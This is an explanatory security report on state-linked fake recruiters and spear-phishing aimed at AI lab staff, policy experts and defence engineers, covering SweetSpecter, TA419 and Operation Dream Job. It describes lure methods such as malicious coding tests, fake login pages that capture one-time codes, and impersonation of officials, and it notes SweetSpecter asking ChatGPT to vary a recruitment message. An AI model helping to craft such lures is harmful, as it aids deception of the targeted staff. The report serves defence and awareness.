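# Protecting AI lab staff from state-sponsored fake recruiters and job offers

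## Recruitment lures and why AI staff receive them

A recruitment lure is a job offer, interview, consulting request or invitation made under false pretences to gain information or access. It is a form of social engineering, which means gaining access by deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system directly. State intelligence services and state-backed hacking groups have used recruitment lures against aerospace and defence engineers, software developers and cryptocurrency firms. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their staff hold secrets of similar value to those of earlier targets and routinely receive job offers from strangers.

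Some of these operations aim to get the target to talk. An invented consultancy pays for a short paper, or an interviewer asks how a team solved a problem, and the target answers, believing this is ordinary professional contact. In counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying, a person who passes information to a foreign service is called a source, whether or not they know whom they are helping. Other operations aim at the target's computer. The fake employer sends a document, a coding test or a link to a login page, and the target installs malware or types in a password that also opens the real employer's systems. A lab can put technical controls on its laptops against malware and stolen passwords, but it has no comparable control over what an engineer says in conversation.

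News reports often discuss lures together with the reverse scheme, in which a false applicant seeks a job with a real employer. North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's identities. *People, Process, Personas* (June 2026), a report by the security firm Nisos, describes one cell of 22 operatives that sent more than 170,000 applications to US companies between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. Nisos concluded that the cell wanted wages for the regime. Such workers often do the job they were hired for, according to the security firm Huntress in The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). AI jobs are among the targets. One applicant approached Nisos itself as a "lead AI architect", according to TechSpective's *Who's Really on the Other End of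 That Job Interview?* A company can meet this threat with identity checks when hiring, but those checks do not protect an existing employee who receives a message from a false recruiter on a private account.

### What a lab has that is worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that training sets for each connection in a model's neural network. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. When Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, VentureBeat reported that the company's security chief spent more time protecting one terabyte-sized file of weights than on any other task. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, explains that weights are a priority because they are the product of a lab's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief can misuse them almost without restriction. The report also introduces five security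 levels, each defined by the strength of the attacker it should withstand.

The people closest to the weights are the researchers who train and adjust models, the engineers who run the servers on which models answer users, and the administrators of the machines that store the weights. Many more people maintain shared code, manage accounts and laptops, or supply the lab with cloud services and software. Their access matters because an intruder can start with a modest account and use it to reach more sensitive systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier RAND report, lists 44 routes to a lab's secrets, including widening the privileges of a stolen account, finding a less well guarded copy of the data, and going through a vendor.

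The report focuses on "algorithmic insights", which are harder to secure than model weights. These are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as model designs, ways of cleaning data, training methods, and tricks for running a finished model faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights gets one working model immediately, while one who steals a training method can apply it to every model they build afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned this technique before it was published could have made each of their later models more usable.

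Failed experiments are valuable too. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese business report on the market for AI staff, says rival firms are buying a "recipe" that includes model size, the mixture of data, the sequence of training steps, and the memory of what went wrong. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, so knowing which ones to skip saves money. A lab's plans are also valuable to a competitor or a government because they show what it will build and on what hardware. Unpublished safety findings can be more dangerous than either, because an internal account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Policy and safety staff may have such plans and findings even if they have no access to model weights.

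The lure depends partly on what the thief wants to steal. A terabyte of model weights can't be passed on in an interview, so a thief who wants weights needs a device, a login or an insider willing to copy the file. An idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety and security, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning the collection of secrets through people, as their top concern. They worried most about staff giving things away in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events. They also judged social engineering feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and $1,000. These are the judgements of a small group, not counts of thefts, but they are consistent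 with how easily ideas can be passed on in conversation. The open habits of AI research make the problem worse, because a researcher may not know which details are publishable and which are trade secrets.

### How intelligence services recruit

Most public writing on recruitment concerns the theft of government secrets. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Randy Burkett's March 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes six steps that a case officer, the intelligence officer who deals with sources, follows to recruit and manage a source. The officer spots someone who could meet a need for information, then assesses whether that person really has access and what might motivate them. Next, the officer builds a relationship and tests how the person responds to small requests. The fourth step is the recruitment itself, and the fifth is handling the source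 through training, tasks and debriefings. Finally, the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends the contact.

CIA officers traditionally used the acronym MICE to explain why people agree to spy: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, in which 47 percent of those active in the first 32 years said they did it for money. The share rose to 74 percent among those exposed in the 1980s. These figures rely on captured spies' own accounts of their motives. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for ideological reasons, without pay, for more than 16 years. According to Burkett, coercion produces angry sources who do just enough to avoid punishment, and CIA training discourages it. Ego covers the wish for recognition and resentment at being passed over by an employer.

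Burkett thinks the list is no longer useful. It leads officers to look for weaknesses and treat sources as hired help, and it doesn't explain well why people continue spying. His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him, then told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern and that it could protect him better if it knew who could expose him. Ames wrote out a list of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Burkett accepts that money brought Ames to the embassy, but thinks flattery and a sense of partnership kept him spying for nine years.

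In place of MICE he proposes RASCLS, which stands for six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour, even a small one.
- Authority: they defer to someone who appears to have standing.
- Scarcity: an opportunity looks better when it may soon be gone.
- Commitment and consistency: having agreed to something minor, people tend to agree to the next thing, so as not to contradict themselves.
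- Liking: they respond to people who resemble and praise them.
- Social proof: they take their cue from what others do.

The experiments behind these principles mostly concern everyday persuasion, such as selling chocolate bars, and Burkett applies the principles to famous spies after the fact, so the article does not show that RASCLS predicts who will spy. It also does not really replace MICE. MICE describes what a person wants and RASCLS describes how someone else gains influence over them, so a defender can use both.

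A job offer is natural cover because ordinary hiring closely resembles both lists. A corporate recruiter also searches for people by what they know, checks their background, takes them to lunch and makes an offer with a deadline. The recruiter is friendly, represents an impressive firm, mentions former colleagues who have already joined, and asks for a little more detail in each round of interviews. Burkett writes that CIA officers often pose as successful businesspeople, sometimes with the power to hire consultants and pay them well, and that the classic first request is for something as dull as an internal telephone directory. An interviewer is expected to ask about an engineer's work, while an officer who befriends the engineer at a party must eventually explain so much curiosity. Candidates also tend to hide a job search from their employer, so colleagues and security officers have less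 chance to notice something odd.

The motives in MICE do not help a security team identify vulnerable employees, because nearly everyone in the profession wants money, recognition or a better mission. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) quotes an executive recruiter who said that researchers change labs partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". The article also cites ideological differences between companies.

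### Why a very large offer is a weak warning sign

Some real job offers in AI since 2025 have been enormous, which weakens the common advice to distrust an offer that looks too good to be true. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) relayed reporting by *WIRED* that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years. A month later, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeated a *New York Times* figure of $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first, for one recruit, 24-year-old Matt Deitke. For comparison, the median chief executive of a large listed American company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

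Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, warned that some of the figures in circulation are disputed or unverified. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Fortune (2025) noted that other reports disputed whether the offers included signing bonuses. The exact sum matters less to someone who receives a recruiting message than the fact that colleagues have had genuine offers of roughly this size.

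The way a genuine recruiter makes contact can look just as odd. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally wrote to hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs by email and WhatsApp. One of them thought the message was a hoax and did not answer for several days, according to OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages*. A security team would want staff to be that cautious, but the message was real. Neither speed nor personal attention is a good clue to whether an approach is genuine. *Meta Pursues AI Talent With Quick Offers, Emails From Zuckerberg* (Huang and Victor) reports that Meta made job offers to people it had not interviewed. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that Zuckerberg had delivered home-made soup to researchers he wanted, and that Chen had started sending soup too (Fortune, 2025).

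Senior AI staff were still changing employers in 2026. In July, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios reported that August that some researchers worried their bargaining power would shrink as AI systems eventually automated more of their work. That worry gives them a reason to answer recruiters quickly. In China, top annual pay packages reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), and more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the large internet firms within a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

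A very large offer is a very weak warning sign for the few hundred people whom Mealha describes as able to build frontier systems at scale, because genuine offers to them can also be that large. It is more useful to most other lab employees. Fortune put research scientists' pay at Meta in 2025 between $305,000 and $581,000, so an administrator or policy analyst offered a nine-figure package by an unknown firm has good reason to doubt it. But a normal salary doesn't show that an offer is genuine, because a fake recruiter can offer one too.

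Real interviewers may also ask about confidential work, so a candidate cannot infer from such a question that the interviewer is a spy. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI staff had used job interviews to collect secrets about Apple hardware. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of encouraging candidates still employed at Apple to study confidential material beforehand and bring components to "show-and-tell" sessions. OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, HR Grapevine (2026) reported, and JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) noted that no court had tested the claims. The Chinese report on AI staff calls interviews the most frequent channel through which technical details leak between firms there, although it gives no count. Candidates do not need to work out whether an interviewer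 is a spy, because the details are equally confidential whoever is asking.

### Criminals use the same lure

Criminals who want money also use fake job offers, so an offer alone is not evidence that a government is behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Help Wanted* (2025) describes one such group in Vietnam, which Google's analysts call UNC6229. The group advertises invented jobs, often remote, to people in digital marketing, both on genuine employment sites and on its own. Because the applicant makes the first contact, a later message from the "employer" looks like a normal reply. That message leads to malware or a fake login page. The criminals want company advertising accounts, which they can sell or use to sell advertising. They can get into these accounts if the applicant is using a work computer or a personal device that has access to them.

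Until the theft, the victim's experience closely resembles that of an engineer targeted by a state-backed group. Google's analysts expressed high confidence about who was behind the operation, and they had tools and infrastructure from several incidents to compare. An employee looking at one message cannot make that comparison. Whether a state is behind the message may also matter less to a lab than it first appears, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use a stolen AI technique can sell it to someone who has them.

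## Approaches to AI company staff and AI policy researchers, 2024 to 2026

Two hacking groups that security analysts link to China have approached people who work on AI. SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI employees in May 2024, posing as a customer with a technical problem. TA419 wrote to American AI policy experts in 2026, impersonating prominent people in their field. Neither group is known to have offered these targets a job, although TA419 invited some to join a committee and SweetSpecter was working on a recruitment message.

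### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, a source that OpenAI calls credible told the company that a group named SweetSpecter was emailing malicious attachments to some of its employees. The source's security team had seen the emails, which went to both work and personal addresses, according to OpenAI's October 2024 case study, *SweetSpecter*. This technique, called spear-phishing, uses deceptive messages written for a few chosen people to try to install malware or obtain passwords.

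The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of apparent ChatGPT error messages while the file installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control a computer and copy its contents. Software companies hear from confused customers every day, so employees had little reason to suspect the email. The security firm Proofpoint, which studied the same campaign, noticed that the sender also wanted to reach "technical personnel". The recipients' computers may therefore not have been the group's main targets.

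OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted, and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached any work account. The company describes the attempts as failed but does not explain what became of the emails to personal accounts, which a company's mail filter cannot scan. For those emails, an employee's safety depended on their email provider and on whether they opened the file. The outside tip gave OpenAI a reason to contact staff about messages its own systems might never have recorded.

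Proofpoint had made the campaign public in May without naming the company. It counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared, from public information, to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* said at the time that phishing is rarely so precise. The count covers only what Proofpoint could observe, and a "direct connection" might include contractors or former employees. The group may not have needed inside help to find people. Proofpoint had seen this malware in a handful of campaigns since November 2023, and almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be public.

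Proofpoint was cautious about who was responsible. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, had found signs that the malware's users worked in Chinese, and Proofpoint saw the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns. It had no further evidence of who was behind the operation. The operators' language may suggest where they come from, but it does not identify their employer. Proofpoint also could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, because the lure mentioned an AI tool and the recipients were AI experts.

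The timing is weaker evidence. Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But Proofpoint first saw the campaign's files that same day, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign, though the wider dispute may have.

### The recruitment message

OpenAI traced the infrastructure behind the emails, found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it, and banned them. An outside source's assessment helped it link the accounts to SweetSpecter. Most of the requests OpenAI lists were technical, such as questions about known software flaws, but in one the user supplied a job recruitment message and asked ChatGPT for variations of it.

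OpenAI classed this request as social engineering. SweetSpecter, which had targeted OpenAI staff, was probably also preparing a recruitment lure. It is unclear from the request who was supposed to receive the message, whether anyone sent it, or whether the supposed job involved AI. In another request in the same category, the group asked which themes would interest government employees. Its previously reported targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, so the message was at least as likely to be meant for officials as for engineers.

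ChatGPT seems to have given the group little help. OpenAI concluded that the operators gained no capability they could not have found in public resources, though the company was assessing the misuse of its own product. A small practical lesson for security teams is that staff who have seen one published lure should not expect the next one to use the same words.

### TA419's invitations to AI policy experts

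Proofpoint published the first public account of TA419, *Hallucinating Credibility*, on 1 October 2026. The group has been trying to steal passwords from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026). Proofpoint regards AI policy as an extension of the group's earlier interests, which included defence, energy and foreign policy.

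*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that in February 2026 TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The message asked for feedback on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a very controversial subject at the time. An analyst who studies the subject would have had good reason to reply. Anthropic's own email defences could do little to stop the message, because an email that only borrows an employee's name need not pass through the company's systems. An intelligence service can therefore use the identities of a lab's staff without contacting them.

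The next approaches began on 8 July. TA419 first used the name of Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office. It later used the name of the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. She once worked at the State Department, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). Some emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report on AI export controls for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

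The opening email did not ask for a password. Only people who replied received a link, supposedly to more information, which led to a fake Microsoft login page. By then the target had already accepted the sender as a correspondent, the kind of small first step described in Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency. The common advice to look for suspicious links would not have helped with the first message.

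Some forms of two-step login would not have helped against the last attack either. The fake page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as they were typed, so both worked as usual. The attackers could then take over the session, the record that keeps a browser logged in. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys. A passkey is a login credential that is stored on a device or in a password manager and works only with the genuine site.

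Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, received an email in Parker's name inviting him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" (AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). He asked others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message in early July.

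Engler responded much as Proofpoint recommends, by treating an unexpected message about one's subject as a possible pretext and verifying it through a separate channel. That response also depended on a vague suspicion and on having colleagues to ask. Proofpoint has not named the other targets or disclosed whether any of them lost an account, so the campaign's success rate is not publicly known beyond this one failed attempt.

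### What TA419 wanted, and who was behind it

TA419's AI campaign was about as narrow as SweetSpecter's. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy at a handful of organisations. The firm thought this choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The word "alone" leaves room for both aims, though the emphasis is on policy. Stan's paraphrase loses this nuance by describing an interest in policy rather than a desire to steal technology.

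That reading fits the people involved. An export-control specialist's mailbox may contain draft recommendations and correspondence with officials, though the specialist is unlikely to have model weights. A foreign government that learns which chips or models the US government plans to restrict can prepare before the rule takes effect. The mailbox may also contain exchanges with lab employees, who consult outside experts on the same questions. Parker said the suspected aim was unsurprising given the competition between the two countries, but she was not certain what the objective had been.

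Proofpoint attributed the activity to a China-aligned group based on its malware, internet infrastructure and targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The targets are the weakest evidence, since other governments also want to know what the United States will do about AI exports. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied conducting cyberespionage and accuses the United States of cyber operations against Chinese interests. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on TA419.

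In July and August 2025 another China-aligned group, TA415, had already posed as the chair of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* reports that the group also used the name of the US-China Business Council, and that its targets mostly worked on US-China relations, trade and economic policy. The practice extends well beyond groups linked to China. An FBI alert warns that malicious actors have impersonated senior American officials since at least 2023, and advises people not to assume that a message claiming to be from a current or former official is authentic. Some impostors asked about US policy or proposed meetings with high-ranking officials.

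### The campaign against security researchers

TA419 wrote mainly to people at institutions. An earlier North Korean campaign shows how a state can infiltrate a research community whose members meet online. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that government-backed operators in North Korea had spent several months posing as security researchers to target people who looked for software flaws at various companies and organisations.

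The operators first built a reputation. They set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts, which shared the blog and praised and reposted one another's posts. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) reports that the blog also carried guest articles by genuine researchers who did not know whom they were helping. When viewers noticed that a video of a supposed discovery was fake, the operators used a second account to insist that it was real. A newcomer who looked them up would have found published work, apparent supporters and respectable contributors, which is roughly what people in an informal field use to judge a stranger.

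After making contact, the operators asked researchers to collaborate, then sent them a software project containing malware. Others were compromised by visiting the blog. In several cases, Weidemann found that malware had reached a researcher's computer shortly after a visit, even though the operating system and browser were fully up to date. These victims understood computer attacks far better than most people, so vigilance and software updates alone cannot be relied on to protect an AI researcher with less security training.

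The operators probably wanted the researchers' unpublished findings. CISA (2021), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned that the attackers sought information that included "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that anyone who knows of them can exploit until the manufacturer fixes them. AI safety researchers sometimes have comparable information, such as an unpublished method of getting past a model's safeguards.

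Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a new campaign, probably by the same operators, after the earlier one was publicized. In one case, they talked with a target about shared interests for months. They moved the conversation from X to an encrypted messaging app and sent a malicious file only after a relationship had formed. A long online acquaintance is therefore poor evidence that the other person is genuine. It may even make the target less likely to check, because it feels awkward to ask a friendly collaborator of several months to prove who they are.

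The comparison with AI safety has limits. Google attributed these campaigns to North Korea, whereas the suspected operators behind SweetSpecter and TA419 are Chinese, and nothing in the Google reports concerns AI researchers. But people in both communities exchange code and drafts with collaborators they have never met, and build their reputations largely by publishing online.

### Which of these approaches involved a job offer

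Only the campaign against security researchers included people posing as recruiters. CyberScoop reported that by March 2021 the North Korean operators had added a fake security company and at least two LinkedIn accounts for supposed recruiters. One claimed to work for a firm with a name very similar to that of Trend Micro, a real security company. The accounts show that the operators saw recruitment as a useful pretext alongside collaboration, but not that it worked, because the compromises Google had confirmed in January came from visits to the blog.

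SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI staff to request technical support and did not offer them work. TA419 asked for an opinion in its February message. Its false July invitations to join an advisory committee were closer to job offers, and were recruitment lures in the broad sense, because a committee seat brings recognition and contacts. But the seat was not a job, and nobody had to consider leaving an employer to accept it, so Engler could ask other people about the invitation without seeming to want a new job.

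Fake recruiters have shown interest in the wider AI profession, for instance through a job platform aimed at AI professionals. None of the reports on these campaigns describes a fake recruiter compromising a frontier lab's staff, or anyone stealing model weights this way. This is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI took about five months to identify itself publicly as SweetSpecter's target, and Proofpoint has not disclosed what happened to most of TA419's targets. An engineer who reveals a training method during a false interview may never learn of the deception, and the conversation leaves no malware for a security firm to find.

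These cases are a stronger reason to prepare lab staff for deceptive approaches in general than to warn them about job offers in particular. An employee who had learned to distrust only recruiters would have had no particular reason to distrust a ChatGPT user with an error message.

### Safety researchers outside the large labs

Many people who study the risks of AI work at small institutes or on their own. The evidence that they are exposed is indirect, since none of these reports singles out AI safety researchers as targets. But TA419 pursued policy experts at think tanks and universities, and the North Korean operators pursued individual researchers through social media. Both methods could be used against AI safety researchers with little change.

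OpenAI's account shows how much help an employee of a large lab receives. A mail filter stopped the messages to work accounts, an outside organisation knew whom to tell, and a security team then worked out which employees to contact. A researcher working alone usually has no security team for anyone to alert. They may use one private email account for everything and open strangers' files on the same laptop that stores their unpublished results. At an institute of ten people, the person who looks after the computers may have another full-time job.

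Independent researchers and small institutes do have some protection. Google warns users of Gmail and Workspace, its package for organisations, when it detects government-backed attackers targeting them. A large email provider may also filter messages better than a small institute could. But these services protect an account on one platform, and the North Korean operators moved their conversations from social media to private messaging apps. Weidemann advised worried researchers to use separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, talking to the research community, opening files from others and doing their own work. A lab can issue a second laptop and pay someone to maintain it, but an independent researcher has to use their own money or grant and put up with moving work between machines.

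A salaried engineer loses very little by deleting every unexpected invitation, but independent researchers often find grants, contracts and co-authors through such messages. Someone early in a career also can't easily turn down a senior figure who asks for help with a report. Advice to distrust all unsolicited contact would cut these researchers off from their livelihood, so many would sensibly disregard it. Checking the sender through a separate channel takes a few minutes, though a newcomer may have fewer people to ask than Engler did.

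Most of these researchers cannot reach model weights, which makes them less attractive to a thief who wants a complete model. Some have other things worth stealing, such as early access to a model or a lab's unpublished test results. Their accounts may also help an intruder reach better-protected people. An outside collaborator with access to shared documents can give an intruder a route into a lab, as a vendor can. An intruder who controls that person's mailbox can write to lab employees in the middle of an existing conversation, from an address they already trust, so checking the address would not reveal the intruder.

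## Operation Dream Job: fake offers to aerospace and defence engineers

North Korean hackers have been sending false job offers to employees of aerospace and defence companies since at least September 2019. Security firms call these attacks Operation Dream Job and attribute them to Lazarus, a group they link to the North Korean government. Lazarus has relied on false job offers for seven years, while for SweetSpecter and TA419 they were at most one pretext among several. The published Lazarus cases therefore show in more detail how a false offer leads to a break-in and where an employer might interrupt it.

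The name comes from *Operation 'Dream Job'* (2020), a report by ClearSky, a private security company that investigated the attacks that summer. Two other firms had already described parts of the campaign. In June 2020 the Slovak firm ESET reported that attackers had used LinkedIn messages to approach employees of specific companies between September and December 2019, according to OCCRP's *Slovak Experts* (2020). McAfee wrote about similar offers in July, without connecting them to ESET's cases. MITRE's *Operation Dream Job*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, notes that by 2022 researchers were using ClearSky's name for all three sets of attacks. It lists targets in the United States, Israel, Australia, Russia and India, so the hackers also targeted countries that were not North Korea's adversaries.

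### Borrowed employers and long conversations

The first known offers used the names of defence companies. In 2019 the fake recruiters claimed to work for Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics, according to ITPro's *Searching for a new job?*, and in 2020 for Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE. Later offers also used the names of technology companies. StaySafeOnline's *Lazarus attackers mimic job recruiters* describes a false Amazon recruiter who approached an employee of a Dutch defence contractor in September 2021, and a false BAE Systems recruiter who targeted a Turkish defence company four months later. In 2022 Google and Symantec reported North Korean offers in the names of Disney, Google and Oracle. An AI researcher would find a message from Google or Meta ordinary, and so would have less reason for suspicion than a defence engineer might have when approached by Amazon.

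ClearSky found that, to gain a target's trust, the attackers sometimes copied a real recruiter's LinkedIn profile, then connected with people at both the supposed employer and the target's own workplace. The target therefore saw familiar names among the fake recruiter's contacts. The impostor proposed a confidential hiring process and kept up the conversation by WhatsApp and telephone for days or weeks. Eventually the target received a file that supposedly described the job.

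Confidentiality helped the attackers, according to ClearSky. It gave the target another reason not to mention the offer to colleagues and gave the recruiter an innocent excuse to move to a private email address.

The method had weaknesses too. The attackers depended almost completely on the target's cooperation, and could lose weeks of work if the target became suspicious. If the target opened the file on a phone or a home network, the attackers might never reach the employer's systems. Their English was also far from perfect in 2020, but staff should no longer count on spotting mistakes, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to correct their writing.

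The attackers searched the computers they infected for documents about security and finance, and ClearSky concluded that they wanted both military information and money. In one of ESET's 2019 cases, they found details of unpaid invoices, posed as the infected company and asked for payment, but did not succeed. *North Korean Hackers Target Israeli Defense Companies* (2020), from the American think tank FDD, suggested that the hackers wanted secrets about missile defence. The choice of targets makes that a reasonable guess, but ClearSky did not identify any stolen design. It found that the group's trojan had been successfully installed in two cases, and said the program could copy data from those computers.

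### The Spanish aerospace company

The attack on an aerospace company in Spain is easier to follow because the company let ESET investigate. The hackers entered its network in 2022, and ESET's *North Korea-linked Lazarus impersonates Meta on LinkedIn to attack an aerospace company* made the case public in 2023 without naming the company.

Someone claiming to recruit for Meta messaged several employees at the targeted company on LinkedIn. One replied, and the recruiter sent two programming exercises, supposedly a required part of the hiring process. The employee downloaded and ran both on a company device. The exercises were in C++, according to SC Media. The files also installed malware, including a remote access trojan that ESET had not seen before. The attackers used that computer to get into the company's network.

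ESET described the goal as espionage but did not say what the attackers took. SC Media connects the case to North Korea's missile programme, noting that United Nations sanctions monitors had previously documented the country's efforts to obtain aeronautical data. This explains why Lazarus would choose such a company, but it does not establish that the attackers took any missile-related documents.

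Taking the programming test was normal for a software developer. Real employers set such tests, and a candidate who refuses one may not get the job. The employee exposed the company by taking the test on a work computer. On a personal machine with no connection to work, the attack would have given the attackers no direct way into the company, a problem for them that ClearSky had described in 2020.

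The company could not stop the attack at the beginning, because it could not see or filter a private LinkedIn conversation, but it had several chances later. The fake recruiter wrote to more than one employee, so a report from any of them before the files arrived would have let the security team warn the rest. Many employees will hesitate to report contact from a recruiter if they think a manager might hear of it, so it helps if the report goes to someone with no say over pay or promotion.

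The next chance to stop the attack came when the files reached the company device. A computer that runs only approved programs would probably have blocked an unknown "quiz". That restriction is easy to impose on an accountant's laptop but much harder on a programmer's, because programmers write and run new programs all day. A frontier lab has the same difficulty with most of its technical staff, so it can instead provide an isolated machine for unfamiliar code or forbid recruitment tests on work devices.

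Once the malware was running, the damage depended on what that computer could reach. The company could have limited it by keeping sensitive designs on separate systems and watching for unusual connections or large transfers. ClearSky had warned that a single infected employee could expose an entire corporate network, and that the employee risked their job and reputation. This personal risk can delay a report and give the intruder more time, because someone who begins to suspect the test an hour later has to admit both to the mistake and to looking for another job.

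### European drone makers

In October 2025 ESET reported another wave, which had begun in late March and targeted at least three European defence companies, some of which made drones. The attackers sent a job description with a PDF reader to open it, and the reader contained malware. According to ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe*, Dream Job's victims are mostly in aerospace and defence, followed by engineering and technology companies, and then media and entertainment.

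CyberScoop reported that ESET thought the operation was probably "at least partially" aimed at drone designs and manufacturing know-how. The evidence was mostly circumstantial. One of the targeted companies helped produce at least two drone models in use in Ukraine, according to TechRadar's *North Korean hackers target European defense firms with dream job scam*, and one of the malicious files referred to drones. DroneXL (2025) adds that North Korea was expanding its own drone production and had been building seven new hangars at Panghyon Airbase. Together these facts make a convincing case for the motive, but they don't establish whether the hackers stole anything useful.

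Manufacturing know-how is the closest parallel to what a frontier lab might lose, such as its unpublished training methods. A country can photograph a drone or recover one from a battlefield and still not know how the manufacturer builds it cheaply and in quantity.

### The attacks of 2026

Dream Job was still running in 2026. In August, Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security firm, described attacks on companies that work on surveillance sensors, drones and robotics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Lazarus Used Post-Quantum Key Exchange to Deliver Zero-Day* lists activity or targeting in France, Germany, Brazil and India. The attacks had been under way since early that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks*. They were much narrower than a North Korean campaign against job seekers that infected more than 30,000 devices,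 according to Starks (2026) in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*.

Some victims saw a job description that appeared to come from Lockheed Martin. Others received instructions to download a PDF viewer from a website that imitated Enveil, a real privacy technology company. The hackers had not broken into Enveil, but they built at least three such sites. Some appeared at the top of search results, which TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* describes as perhaps the biggest finding of the investigation.

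In 2020, ClearSky advised job seekers to ask for a link to a careers portal instead of a document, and to compare the offer with the company's official website. That advice was sensible then, but it is weaker now because a candidate who searches for that website online may find the attackers' version first. Checking an offer still works if the candidate starts from an address or telephone number they already have reason to trust. This is easy with Lockheed Martin and harder with a small firm the candidate had not heard of before. Check Point recommended that companies treat unsolicited messages from recruiters with the same suspicion as a download from an unknown source.

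The hackers also had a flaw in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. Check Point reported it on 28 July 2026 and Microsoft released a fix on 11 August. Until then, even a fully updated computer was vulnerable. The flaw let the attackers take complete control of a machine after the victim had opened their software, so they still had to deceive someone first. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, said that Lazarus had used a flaw in one of Windows' own drivers at least three times in two years. He also warned, in SC Media's *DPRK’s Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign*, that a company that repaired the highest-rated flaws first would have left this one for later, because Microsoft had rated it below 42 others that it fixed on the same day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal civilian agencies until 25 August to install the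 fix.

In at least one case, the attackers wrote to new victims through a company they had already breached, which *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (Paganini, 2026) identifies as a French organisation. A frontier lab faces the same risk from its vendors and outside collaborators.

### Iranian job offers and research with Gemini

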